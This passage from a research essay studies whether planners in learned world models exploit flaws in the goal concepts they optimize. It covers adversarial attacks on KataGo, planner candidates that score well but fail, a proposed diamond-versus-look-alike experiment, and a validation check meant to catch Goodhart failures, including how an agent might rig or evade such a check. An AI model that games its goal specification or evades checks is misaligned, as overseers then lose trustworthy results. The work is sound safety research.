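| KataGo in December 2023, trained on known positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People can hardly see the differences and find all the versions equally easy to stop, but what the defended programs learned from one version did not carry over to the next. Training the attacker that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that makes the December 2023 program give away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo made 512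 visits per move.

The defences had some effect. Attackers won less often against a program that searched more, and after the nine rounds the program took more effort to beat at high levels of search. But thousands of examples of one mistake did not teach the network the general idea that an amateur picks up quickly. In terms of the 200 holes, each correction closed a few and left similar ones open nearby.

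The attackers were separate programs trained to find KataGo's mistakes, which weakens the comparison with a retargeted planner. KataGo's own search was not aimed at positions that its network misjudged, and against ordinary opponents KataGo plays far better than any person. The optimist could fairly say that a planner will seldom encounter errors in its concepts if it isn't searching for them. If the planner ranks plans only by the concept's response, however, its search is closer to the attackers', and the Go results suggest that feedback from its failures will be slow to make the concept safe.

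### Which failures feedback repairs

Prediction-error feedback acts directly on only one of the three kinds of failure, prediction failures. It can repair these if the system survives its mistakes, explores as well as exploits, and has a model that can fit the new data. Agrawal and colleagues' results suggest that the repair may take more than a few rounds of retraining.

Prediction errors usually don't correct a flawed concept, because a plan that exploits the flaw, such as covering the spot with the block's shadow, goes exactly as predicted. Experience can still help indirectly if a later task requires the model to distinguish the block from its shadow and so learn a better concept. Someone must then change the goal to use that concept, unless the planner has the referent goal and asks what people meant.

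Feedback may even make tampering worse. A robot that is unsure whether a photograph will satisfy its concept can try it once and find that it does. This confirms the prediction, so the planner can rely on the trick from then on.

Better predictions can also make a previously harmless fault in the concept harmful. Suppose the money-managing system first estimates that its printer has a 50% chance of producing convincing notes. Honest work earns the money 60% of the time, so the system chooses that. After using the printer for ordinary jobs, it correctly raises its estimate to 90%. The planner now chooses to counterfeit, although the money concept has not changed.

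## Replaying a planner's candidate plans to see where its score departs from reality

When Zeng and colleagues studied failed attempts to move a cube, they returned the simulator to the moment of decision and ran one plan that the planner had not chosen. A tester who runs every candidate plan this way also learns how well the score ranks plans in general, and whether the world model or the concept causes the bad rankings.

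### The matched-candidate test

Min and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Save the simulator's complete state at the moment of decision, including speeds and contacts between objects.
2. List the plans that the search compared, with the predicted score of each.
3. Restore the saved state, run one plan, and record the final image and the objects' final positions. Repeat for every plan.
4. Encode each final image and compute the realised score from it.
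5. Rank the plans by predicted score, by realised score and by true outcome, and compare the three rankings.

All the plans must begin from the same state. Ordinary validation uses recordings, which contain only one course of action from each state. Recent motion in a recording is often enough to predict the next action, so a model can predict recordings well without learning what a different action would have done.

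Comparing predicted with realised scores tests the world model, and comparing realised scores with true outcomes tests the concept. A tester needs both comparisons, and *CARE-WM* (2026) also treats them as separate requirements. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a model's predicted and realised scores both depend on its own encoder, so agreement between them shows only that the model is self-consistent.

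The usual measure of agreement is rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. It can stay high despite the kind of error that a hard search exploits. If a score puts 299 plans in the right order but places the worst of all 300 at the top, the rank correlation is still 0.98, yet the planner picks the worst plan. A tester should therefore also check how good the top-scoring plans are. Min and colleagues do this by averaging the physical error of the 30 best-scoring plans.

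The test requires plans whose results differ enough for the score to rank them. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), a modified version of LeWorldModel reached a rank correlation of 0.84 on easy scenes but only 0.12 on harder ones, where the plans typically moved the object by less than three pixels. The score must also refer to a moment that the system will actually reach, because some planners look a long way ahead, carry out only the first part of the plan and then plan again. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the end of the full plan can make a usable model look bad, and that scoring the end of the executed part repaired planning on Push-T and in the two-room task.

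### Results for five kinds of world model

Min and colleagues tested five families of world models on Push-T, the two-room task, Reacher and Cube. LeWorldModel and PLDM learn their own encoders, PreJEPA and DINO-WM use frozen ones, and DreamerV3 keeps a running memory of past images and actions. For each of 64 starting states per task, all five models scored the same 300 plans, taken from the last round of LeWorldModel's planner. The simulator therefore had to run 76,800 plans in total.

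The table gives rank correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | LeWorldModel, predicted | LeWorldModel, realised | Other four, predicted | Other four, realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 | 0.27 to 0.63 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Push-T | 0.193 | 0.631 | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.56 |
| Two rooms | 0.060 | 0.300 | 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.32 to 0.71 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.00 to 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.00 |

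On Reacher, LeWorldModel's encoder ranks the outcomes almost perfectly when given the real images, so nearly all the misranking comes from the predictions. On Push-T, the misranking comes from both the encoder and the predictions, because many plans are still misranked with real images (the rank correlation is 0.631). For the other four models, realised scores were clearly better than predicted scores on both measures (ranking and the quality of the top 30) in 9 of 16 model-task combinations.

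Some of the prediction errors came from missing input. PLDM's predicted scores on Reacher had a rank correlation of 0.44 when the model received only the current frame. The correlation rose to 0.72 when the same weights also received the real preceding frames.

On Cube, scoring the real outcomes gave no clear improvement for any of the five models, and neither ranking was closely related to the true outcome. The plans did differ in quality, since the physically best 30 left the cube about 1.5 cm closer to its goal than 30 random plans would have. Ties don't explain the result either, because the realised scores were just as uninformative at starting states where all 300 outcomes were different. The distance between latent states failed as a score, but the latent state may still contain the cube's position in a form that this distance doesn't reflect.

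With LeWorldModel, the 30 plans with the best predicted scores included only about three or four of the 30 with the best realised scores, depending on the task. Two random sets of 30 drawn from the same 300 plans would share three on average. This seems at first to conflict with the planner's success on roughly nine out of ten Push-T problems.

### How a planner succeeds with a poor final ranking

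In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested two released models, DINO-WM and the related JEPA-WM. They executed 64 plans from each model's own planner in 144 episodes per task. They measured the quality of the top-scoring plan on a scale where 0 means always picking the best plan available and 1 means picking at random.

On Push-T and in a maze, the top-scoring plan rated between 0.3 and 0.4 in the first round, before any selection, and about 0.6 in the last round. By then the planner has discarded low-scoring plans for several rounds, so the model distinguishes little between the remaining plans. Zhang and Li suggest that these plans still differ mainly in the ways the score measures least well. The optimizer's curse would add to this, since plans that the model overrates are more likely to survive each round.

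Which plan is chosen from the final round matters less after a wide search. With 30 rounds of 300 plans in the maze, JEPA-WM's top-scoring plan reached the goal in 75.7% of episodes, and a random plan from the same final round did so in 76.9%. The search had already moved the whole group of plans to a good region. Replanning then raised success from 77% to 91%. The choice mattered more with a smaller search of 5 rounds of 64 plans. The last round contained a successful plan in 130 of the 144 episodes, but the top-scoring plan succeeded in only 81.

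A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a score stays reliable when a planner searches for plans that score well, because replanning and generally good candidates can make up for a poor choice. Replanning helps much less if the first mistake can't be undone.

Zhang and Li's results also count against the idea that more search always makes exploitation worse. With the same model and score, the wider search raised the success of a single Push-T plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. But they compared only two search sizes, so they could not have seen a rise and fall between them like the one Tian and colleagues found on the wall task. Lu and colleagues compared more sizes and found that, as they added candidates, choices based on realised scores kept improving while choices based on predicted scores levelled off.

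The source of the plans can also affect the diagnosis. For DINO-WM on Push-T, Min and colleagues found that realised scores doubled the rank correlation, from 0.28 to 0.56, but Zhang and Li found that they hardly improved the top choice, which went from 0.57 to 0.51. The two studies measure different things, and Zhang and Li's success test includes the pusher's position as well as the block's. But Min and colleagues also used plans from LeWorldModel's planner, whereas Zhang and Li used plans that DINO-WM's own score had already selected. To find the errors a planner will exploit, a tester should use that planner's own candidates.

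Even the candidate plans include only what one search happened to find. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) searches for errors more deliberately. It takes a recorded action and its observed result, searches near that action for a different one that the model predicts will match the result even better, and then runs the new action in the simulator. Some of these new actions did not lead to the observed result.

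### Large errors that leave the choice unchanged

Most of a world model's average prediction error may have little effect on which plan the planner chooses. Let *p*<sub>j</sub> be the latent state that the model predicts for plan *j*, let *z*<sub>j</sub> be the one it computes from the real outcome, and let *p̄* and *z̄* be their averages over all the plans. Then

average of ‖*p*<sub>j</sub> − *z*<sub>j</sub>‖² = ‖*p̄* − *z̄*‖² + average of ‖(*p*<sub>j</sub> − *p̄*) − (*z*<sub>j</sub> − *z̄*)‖²

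The first term on the right is the *shared error*, which affects every plan in the same way. The second is the *plan-specific error*, which measures how badly the model predicts the differences between plans.

In an invented example, the latent state has two numbers, the block's position relative to the spot and the brightness of the picture. The goal is (0, 0), and the cost is the squared distance from it.

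| | Plan A (cost) | Plan B (cost) | Average squared error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | (1, 0) (1) | (3, 0) (9) | | A |
| Brightness wrong for both plans | (1, 10) (101) | (3, 10) (109) | 100 | A |
| Plans confused with each other | (2.5, 0) (6.25) | (1.5, 0) (2.25) | 2.25 | B |
| Position wrong by the same amount | (−2, 0) (4) | (0, 0) (0) | 9 | B |

The brightness error is by far the largest but does no harm. The plan-specific error in the third row is 44 times smaller but reverses the choice. The last row shows that a shared error can also do harm if it points along the direction in which the plans differ.

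Min and colleagues tested this on 256 new starting states per task with the four models other than LeWorldModel. They used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time. The shared error was clearly larger than the plan-specific error in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. In 6 of those 14, correcting only the plan-specific error gave both a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. Correcting only the shared error was not clearly better in any combination.

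DINO-WM on Reacher, tested on the earlier set of 64 starts, is the most extreme case. Correcting the shared error removed 92% of the total error but left the rank correlation unchanged at about 0.63. Correcting the plan-specific error raised the correlation to 0.84, although it removed less than 8% of the total error.

This comparison somewhat favours the plan-specific correction, which gives separate information about each of the 300 plans, while the shared correction gives only a single average. The result also depends on the setting. In a separate study, Min and colleagues ran the average of LeWorldModel's top 30 plans, as its planner does, and correcting the shared error worked better on Push-T and Reacher. The safe conclusion is that the size of an error doesn't show how much it affects the choice of plan.

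Lu and colleagues use this to tighten the bound on a planner's loss. If a model overstates every plan's cost by 10, the largest gap between predicted and realised cost is 10, so the earlier bound allows a loss of 20. But the planner still picks the best plan, because the error is the same for all of them. They therefore shift and stretch the predicted costs to fit the realised ones as closely as possible, which can't change their order, then measure the largest remaining gap. The planner's loss in realised cost is at most twice that gap. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, improvements in the planner's choices had a rank correlation of 0.82 with reductions in an average version of this gap, compared with 0.61 for reductions in prediction error.

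### Why retraining may not improve the choice

Training on squared error can even reward a model for understating the differences between plans. Let *g* be the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones, and let *c* measure how well their directions agree, from 1 for perfect agreement to 0 for none. The plan-specific error, as a fraction of the real differences, is

1 + *g*² − 2*gc*

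which is smallest when *g* = *c*. If the directions agree only weakly, say *c* = 0.3, predicting differences of the right size gives an error of 1.4. Shrinking them to 30% of their real size gives 0.91. The error has fallen by a third, and the model is no better at telling which plan leads where.

On Push-T, Min and colleagues found that further training reduced the predicted differences from 71% to 25% of their real size at the longest range they tested, with no clear improvement in direction. In the extreme case, they removed the training term that stops LeWorldModel's encoder from mapping every image to nearly the same point. Prediction error fell to a few millionths, but success on Push-T dropped from 92% to 2%.

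The researchers then tried to train better models. They froze LeWorldModel's encoder and trained its predictor with six objectives, several of which targeted the differences between plans. They repeated this three times on each of four tasks, for a total of 72 training runs. They tested two of the new objectives in closed-loop planning, where the system acts, takes a new image and plans again, and compared them with the same amount of ordinary training. Neither gave a confirmed gain on any task. On Reacher, for example, one objective reduced the plan-specific error by 8.4%, but the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −8.1 to +3.5.

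The margins are too wide to rule out gains of a few points, but the experiment shows that a clear improvement in the diagnostic measure needn't visibly improve planning. The ordinary extra training lowered success on Push-T from 89% to 82%. A larger follow-up tested four predictions, fixed in advance, on 2,048 new starting states. It confirmed one, contradicted another, and left the two about better choices of plan unresolved.

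### A concept that works on real states and fails on imagined ones

Singh trained a cost function to estimate the number of steps to a goal. It worked much less well with LeWorldModel's original weights than with the weights from his own reproduction. To find out why, he evaluated it on real states and on the imagined states that the predictor produced when run forward under the recorded actions.

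| Model weights | Error on real states (frames) | Error on imagined states (frames) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's reproduction of LeWorldModel | 12.5 | 12.9 | 3% |
| LeWorldModel's original weights | 10.4 | 18.0 | 74% |
| Original weights, cost also trained on imagined states | 7.4 | 8.2 | 11% |

On real states, the cost looked more accurate with the original weights than with the reproduction. A tester who checked only real states would have preferred the original weights, even though the cost failed with them. The difference probably comes from the predictors, since the original's one-step prediction error was about three and a half times the reproduction's.

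Planning with the cost in the last row still did much worse than planning with decoded position, even though that row looks like a successful repair. One possible reason is that Singh's imagined states came from recorded actions, whereas a search picks out unusual actions that score well. A concept can be accurate on ordinary imagined states and still be wrong on the ones that a search finds. The 3% and the 74% come from only two sets of weights, so they show how much the problem can vary but are little evidence of how common it is.

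### Planning with perfect predictions

The most direct way to remove prediction failures is to replace the world model's predictor with the simulator. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does this with LeWorldModel. For every plan in every round of the search, the researchers copied the current state into a second simulator, ran the plan, and encoded the final image. On Push-T, setting the positions did not restore the physics engine's internal state, so they had to reset the simulator and repeat every action since the start of the episode.

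This arrangement guarantees that the predicted and realised scores are the same, so any remaining failure must come from the score or the search. Each row of the table gives success rates on 100 problems. The last two columns use a different score.

| Task | Steps to goal | Latent distance, learned predictor | Latent distance, perfect predictor | Graph distance, learned predictor | Graph distance, perfect predictor |
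|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 25 | 92 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Two rooms | 50 | 65 | 58 | 100 | 100 |
| Two rooms | 75 | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 |
| Cube | 25 | 44 | 56 | 59 | 76 |
| Cube | 50 | 44 | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Cube | 100 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 |
| Push-T | 25 | 90 | 94 | 88 | 95 |
| Push-T | 50 | 43 | 58 | 61 | 84 |
| Push-T | 100 | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 |

Perfect predictions mostly helped on Cube and Push-T. (Min and colleagues' Cube result covers only plans from a search's last round, whereas here the exact scores guided every round.) But in the two-room task, perfect predictions made planning slightly worse at all three distances. At 25 steps, 11 problems went from success to failure and 3 went from failure to success. An imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the drop at this distance alone is weak evidence.

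In all 11 new failures, the agent stopped beside the doorway, between 32 and 68 pixels from the goal. Moving from there towards the goal first raises the latent distance and lowers it only close to the goal, so a planner with perfect predictions correctly scores every short move as worse than staying put. You and colleagues suggest that the learned predictor's errors made some forward moves look better than they were, which partly offset the flaw in the distance measure and got the agent past the obstacle. Perfect predictions removed that offset. The money-managing system failed in a similar way when it got an accurate estimate of how good its printer was.

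You et al. tried to repair the score with the graph distance shown in the table. They encoded 5,000 recorded images and linked each to its nearest neighbours in latent space. The new score is the length of the shortest route along these links from a plan's final state to the goal. In the two-room task, this route goes through the doorway instead of across the wall. With perfect predictions, planning with the new score solved every problem in that task, which confirms that the latent distance had caused the failures. The new score also raised success on Cube by about 20 to 36 points. LeWorldModel's latent state must therefore contain useful information about the cube, even though the latent distance could not rank the final plans that Min et al. tested.

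You et al. also checked whether the planner had been exploiting the predictor by choosing plans whose predicted final states lay close to the goal but far from anything in the training data. If so, the graph might have helped only by penalising such states. They tested a version that kept this penalty but measured ordinary latent distance between points on the graph. For goals 75 steps away in the two-room task, success rose from 27% to 41% with the penalty alone, and to 95% with the full graph. On Cube and Push-T, the penalty alone lowered success slightly. Most of the improvement in these tasks therefore came from correcting the concept's measure of distance, and little came from keeping the planner near familiar states.

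The repaired score also had errors. For one training run, a graph contained two links that crossed the wall, joining places that are close in latent space but far apart by any passable route. On problems where the shortest route used those links, the planner succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 96% on the rest.

### What carries over to a planner inside a network

All of this evidence comes from small simulated tasks, and most of it is in recent preprints. People wrote all the planners, so a tester could get a complete list of candidate plans with a score for each. A trained network may have no such list. In the Sokoban network, researchers can read competing routes as they form and could try forcing the player along each one. But that network has no separate score for a route, so they would need a substitute, such as how strongly each route is active, and would have to show that it determines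 which route the network follows. Even listing the alternatives would be difficult in language models, where the known traces of planning are patchier.

Comparing realised scores with true outcomes is much easier, because it doesn't require access to the planner. An engineer needs only the concept, a varied set of plans to run from the same starting point, and an independent measurement of the results. The test could be done before retargeting. A concept that ranks real outcomes badly, as the latent distance did among the final plans on Cube, is a poor choice of goal however good the planner is. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a concept is a good goal, because the plans would not come from a search for that concept's highest scores. Zhang and Li's results suggest that rankings get worse once such a search has narrowed the candidates, so the engineer would have to repeat the test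 on the retargeted planner's own plans.

Two requirements will be hard to meet outside a simulator. The first is restoring the same starting point before each plan is run. An engineer can restore a program running on an isolated computer from a saved copy, but not a company's finances or a person who has already read a message. The second is knowing the true value of the concept being scored. The simulator supplies the cube's true position, but for "what the user intends" somebody has to judge every outcome, possibly hundreds for each starting point.

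The numbers from these studies are unlikely to transfer to internal concepts. The goal in these studies is a picture of a whole scene, and a concept that responds to one property of the scene could rank plans much better or much worse. The most effective corrections are not a usable fix either, because they require the real outcome of every plan, and a system that had those outcomes would not need to predict them.

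## Designing an experiment on a retargeted search

No published experiment appears to have set a learned planner's goal to one of the network's own concepts and then measured whether the planner exploits it. Some come close. Singh had a planner score plans by positions that a linear probe read from the latent state, but the planner was hand-written, and he didn't look for plans that fool the probe. Bush and colleagues edited a learned planner's plans but didn't change its goal.

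The nearest case in a language model is probably *Features as Rewards* by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026). They trained probes on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to estimate whether it had made something up and whether a correction fixed the error. They rewarded the model for corrections the probes rated highly, and at test time picked the highest-rated of 32 candidates. The whole system made things up 58% less often than the original model, though only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors unaided. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, much as the current-concept goal uses a fixed copy of the concept. So mild optimization against an internal concept can do some good, but this system doesn't compare predicted futures and chooses among only 32 candidates.

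The protocol below is a proposed direct test. It starts with a hand-written planner, because its candidate plans are easy to count and log, and moves to a learned planner once the measurements work.

### A workshop with diamonds and a cheaper look-alike

The proposed world is a small simulated workshop that the model sees through a camera. An agent can dig a diamond out of rock and carry it to a warehouse in about eight steps. It can also fuse two powders in a kiln, which takes two steps and gives a stone whose colour depends on the powders. One pair of powders gives the Liemond, a clear stone that looks like a diamond. The simulator tracks what every object is, so the true outcome is the number of diamonds in the warehouse after 40 steps. A plan succeeds if it leaves at least three there.

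The training recordings show the kiln with every pair of powders except that one. A model that has learned how the colours combine can still predict a clear stone. The engineer should search the simulator's logs to confirm that no Liemond appears. The engineer should also train the encoder from scratch, because the internet photographs used to pretrain an encoder may include glass gems.

The grounding argument applies only to differences that affect what the model has to predict. To test it fairly, the proposal uses two kinds of Liemond in separate runs. One is half the weight of a diamond, and a gauge on the wall shows the total weight in the warehouse, so a model needs to track weight to predict the picture. The other weighs the same as a diamond and differs only in how it breaks, and nothing breaks in the recordings. The grounding argument gives some reason to expect the concept to exclude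 the light Liemond, but no reason to expect it to exclude the other.

The world model trains only on prediction, without rewards or labels, as LeWorldModel does. The engineer then fits a linear probe that reads the number of diamonds from the latent state, and measures the probe's error on held-out recordings. This error is useful to know, but it isn't enough to determine whether the planner would exploit the probe. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four versions of a world model on Push-T whose probes recovered the physical state almost equally well, with accuracy differing by less than 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their planning success ranged from 49% to 93%.

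### Raising the number of plans from 1 to 10,000

The planner uses the frozen probe as its goal. Each plan's predicted score is the probe's output on the predicted final state. For every starting position, a generator trained on the recordings produces 10,000 candidate plans in a fixed order. The planner chooses from the first 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and then all 10,000, so only the number of plans changes.

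*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used fixed sets of plans in a similar way. On Metaworld, a collection of robot-arm tasks, at least one of 30 plans taken from demonstrations worked in 95% of tasks. Choosing a plan by its realised score succeeded in 80% of tasks. Choosing by DINO-WM's predicted score succeeded in 50%, barely more than the 45% for choosing at random.

With 300 starting positions and 10,000 short plans for each, the simulator has to run 3 million plans once. The engineer then knows the true outcome of every candidate and can look up which plan ranks highest under any score. A separate run should use the cross-entropy planner, also with 10,000 plans per starting position, because it may find plans that exploit flaws in the score and aren't in the fixed set.

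A simple calculation shows what to expect. Suppose that one candidate in 20 delivers enough diamonds and one in 1,000 fills the warehouse with Liemonds. If the concept accepts Liemonds, any such plan wins, because Liemonds are so much quicker to make. With *r* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.001, the chance that *N* candidates include a good plan and no Liemond plan is

(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> − (1 − *q* − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>

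| Plans compared | Success if the concept accepts Liemonds | Success if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 100% |

An experimenter who stopped at 100 plans would report that searching harder improves the system, whichever column was true. A real fall would probably be less dramatic, because a concept may accept only some Liemonds or score them slightly below diamonds.

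For every chosen plan, the engineer logs the predicted score, the realised score and the true outcome. The gaps between them separate prediction failures from concept failures. (The agent can't reach the camera, so this first version leaves out tampering.)

### Switching feedback on

In the main condition, the world model's weights stay fixed. A second copy of the model learns from its planner's mistakes over, say, ten rounds. In each round, the planner chooses plans for new starting positions, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on an equal mix of the results and the original kind of recording. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee relies on this mixture. A third copy gets the same amount of extra training, but only on the original kind of recording. Comparing the second and third copies shows whether training on the planner's mistakes has an effect beyond that of extra training alone.

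The experiment could also vary how long the recordings run. If they stop when a stone reaches the warehouse, equal-weight Liemonds give the model no prediction error to learn from. In a second version, the recordings continue as a press squeezes every stone and the Liemonds shatter, so the model can learn from prediction error that the stones differ. Comparing the two versions would show whether the grounding argument works when the difference eventually appears in the recordings.

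After the last round, the engineer should refit the probe on the original labelled pictures, which contain no Liemonds, and report results for both the old and the new probe. If the engineer adds labelled Liemonds, any improvement may come from those labels.

### Replacing one part at a time

The main controls replace the predictor, the concept or both with something perfect.

| Predictor | Concept | Where the fault lies if more search lowers success |
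|---|---|---|
| Learned | Probe | Either part, or both |
| Simulator | Probe | The concept |
| Learned | Reader fitted with Liemonds included | Mostly the predictor |
| Simulator | True count of diamonds | The experiment itself |

A perfect concept is hard to combine with a learned predictor, because the true count exists only for real states and the predictor produces latent ones. The closest substitute is a reader that the engineer fits to true counts, this time with Liemonds among the examples. Singh's learned cost did well on real states but failed on imagined ones, so the engineer should test this reader on predicted states too. If the reader can't tell the stones apart even on real states, the latent state may not contain the difference, and this row of the table can't isolate the predictor.

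A planner in the simulator rows that stands still with a low score hasn't exploited anything. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that scoring plans by distance to a goal can make a planner freeze even when its predictions are perfect.

Another control changes only the goal, to one the system was trained on. The workers in the recordings often deliver bricks, so the generator has learned to produce good brick plans, and bricks have no look-alike. If success with bricks also drops as the search grows from 100 to 10,000 plans, the cause is general error in the world model, not something specific to the new goal. If the planner never delivers bricks, it is too weak to test anything.

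The engineer can also swap the goals, choosing plans by the brick score but counting diamonds. Zhang and Li scored plans against the goal of a different episode. On three of their four tasks, this made the top choice from the planner's last round no better than a random one. On other sets of candidates, the plans chosen this way were still better than random ones, so part of the score's advantage there did not depend on the particular goal. In the workshop, for example, any busy plan might score higher than an idle one.

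Finally, the experiment needs a case where exploitation should appear. Jia and colleagues damaged DINO-WM's predictor by storing its numbers with 6 bits of precision. The share of the planner's failures in which the model scored a failing plan above a known solution rose from 22% to 80%. If a similarly damaged model shows no change in the workshop, the measurements aren't sensitive enough.

### Whether the planner fools the model or only the probe

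If the planner fills the warehouse with Liemonds, the model's own concept of a diamond may include them, which would count against the grounding argument. Alternatively, the planner may have found states that the researcher's probe misclassifies as diamonds but the rest of the model represents correctly. That would show only that the researcher read the concept badly.

One way to separate the two is to obtain a prediction that doesn't involve the probe. Suppose the workshop has a grinding wheel that gives off sparks when it touches a diamond, and the recordings show this. The engineer takes the predicted state at the end of the winning plan, adds the action of holding one of the stones to the wheel, and runs the world model forward. If it predicts sparks, the model itself treats the stone as a diamond. If it predicts no sparks while the probe still counts a diamond, the planner has fooled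 only the probe. (The engineer needs another reader to detect the sparks, but the planner never searched against that one.)

Fitting five probes on separate sets of labelled pictures also helps. The planner is given one probe, and the other four are used to check its winning plans. If those four detect no diamonds, the planner has exploited a quirk of the probe it was given. Agreement among all five is less conclusive, because none was trained on a Liemond and they may share a mistake.

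A final probe, fitted after the search with Liemonds labelled, tests whether the latent state distinguishes the two stones. If the state does distinguish them and the model also predicts no sparks, a better reader would probably fix the goal. If neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe can separate the stones, the representation has probably merged them, and the model needs different training.

Feedback complicates this because training can move a concept within a network. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models with penalties based on a probe's readings of their internal representations. They describe three ways the original probe can stop working: the concept moves to another direction, disappears from that layer, or survives in a form that a linear probe can't read. In most of their settings, a newly fitted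 linear probe found the concept again. The original probe stayed largely reliable when the training signal did not flow back through its score.

In the proposed experiment, the world model trains only on prediction error, so training does not reward it for fooling the probe. Its representation may still shift, and the old probe may then become inaccurate, so the feedback condition needs a refitted probe. If an engineer also trained the world model to raise the score, the problem that Fel and colleagues studied would arise directly.

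### Checking plans against a second specification

In machine learning, developers detect overfitting by testing a model on data they kept out of its training. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Jeremy Gillen suggests doing the same with goals. People describe what they want in several overlapping ways and split the descriptions into a target goal and a validation goal. The planner optimizes only the target goal. If its plan also satisfies the validation goal, that is good evidence that it hasn't found a loophole.

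In his simplest example, a user asks for coffee, and the target is hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. The validation goal might include that the house stays quiet, energy and water use stay normal, and the number of people in the house doesn't change. For the workshop, the target is the diamond score, and the validation goal could be that the gauge shows the right weight for that many diamonds and the kiln has used no more power than usual. The engineer would record how many Liemond plans this check catches and how many good plans it rejects.

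Gillen points out that people may keep revising the goal until a plan passes the check, which amounts to training on the validation set. Gillen also notes that a planner with information about the check may look for plans that evade it. Repeated attempts are dangerous even if the planner has no such information. Suppose the check has an independent 5% chance of missing each bad plan. If the 20 best-scoring plans are all bad and the system tries them in turn until one passes, it accepts a bad plan 64% of the time.

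For more capable planners, Gillen suggests building the check into the goal: pursue the target if the target is correctly specified, and otherwise shut down. To find out which applies, the agent works out what plan it would make for the target alone and tests that plan against the validation goal. It must treat the result as a fact it can't influence, like a fact about the past, so that it has no reason to rig the test. As a precaution, Gillen would make shutting down worth more to the agent than carrying on, so that if it rigged the test anyway, it would rig it towards shutdown. He admits that specifying the belief that the result can't be influenced could be very difficult in an advanced AI. The workshop would test only the simpler idea, with a planner that has no information about the check.

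One commenter objected that loopholes don't differ in principle from clever solutions nobody expected, so a check that blocks one will block the other. For example, an agent that finds a forgotten box of real diamonds might fail a check on how much rock it has dug. Gillen replied that a loophole exploits a gap between the specification and what people want, and that a validation goal should contain only things people want. By that standard, the amount of rock dug doesn't belong in the check, and kiln power belongs only if the owner cares about it.

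On the wall task, Tian and colleagues tried to tell working plans from failing ones using only the model's predictions. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted endings of failing plans looked as close to the training data as real frames did. A validation goal that relies on the same predictions may therefore add little as a check.

Tian and colleagues' remedy uses information that the standard score ignores. A small network infers what actions should have produced consecutive predicted states, and the search penalizes plans whose actions differ. Success rose from 39% to 76%. But the planner optimizes against this check, and when they doubled the number of search rounds, success fell to 65%, though it hardly changed on two other tasks. That gives some support to Gillen's advice to keep the check out of the search. The penalty targets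 faulty predictions, so it wouldn't catch a correctly predicted Liemond.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose 80% of plans succeed when the planner compares 100, and the engineer wants to detect a fall to 70% at 10,000. If the two conditions used different starting positions, the number needed in each would be about

*n* = [ 1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) ]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

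where *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.8, *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.7 and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The answer is 294 starting positions per condition, or 392 for a 90% chance.

Using the same starting positions in both conditions usually needs fewer. McNemar's test, which Jia and colleagues use, looks only at the starts whose result changed. Let *b* be the share that went from success to failure and *c* the share that went the other way. Then

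*n* = [ 1.96 √(*b* + *c*) + 0.84 √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) ]² / (*b* − *c*)²

| Success to failure | Failure to success | Starts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 108 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 20% | 10% | 234 |
| 24% | 14% | 296 |

In the last row, whether a start succeeded in one condition doesn't help predict whether it succeeded in the other, so pairing has no benefit. The two-room task with perfect predictions, where 11 starts in 100 got worse and 3 got better, is closer to the top of the table. A plan for 300 starts is large enough even for the worst row, and it gives about a 97% chance of detecting the fall in the second row.

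These figures apply to one trained world model, and another training run might give a different result. Suppose the fall varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With three models and 300 starts each, the average fall would have to reach about 14 points to be significant, and even unlimited starts would only reduce that to about 12. With five models and 300 starts each, the threshold is 7 points, so the experiment should use at least five separately trained models. Five models, 300 starts and five search sizes make 7,500 choices per condition, nearly all of them looked up from the same 3 million runs.

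The engineer should specify the main comparison, 100 plans against 10,000, before seeing any results. Picking the search size with the highest success and measuring the drop from there would exaggerate it because of the optimizer's curse. Lu and colleagues similarly fixed nine hypotheses before labelling any of their test data.

### What each result would mean

The table assumes that the candidates include Liemond plans and that the planner does well with bricks.

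| Result as the number of plans rises | Most likely explanation | Effect on the debate |
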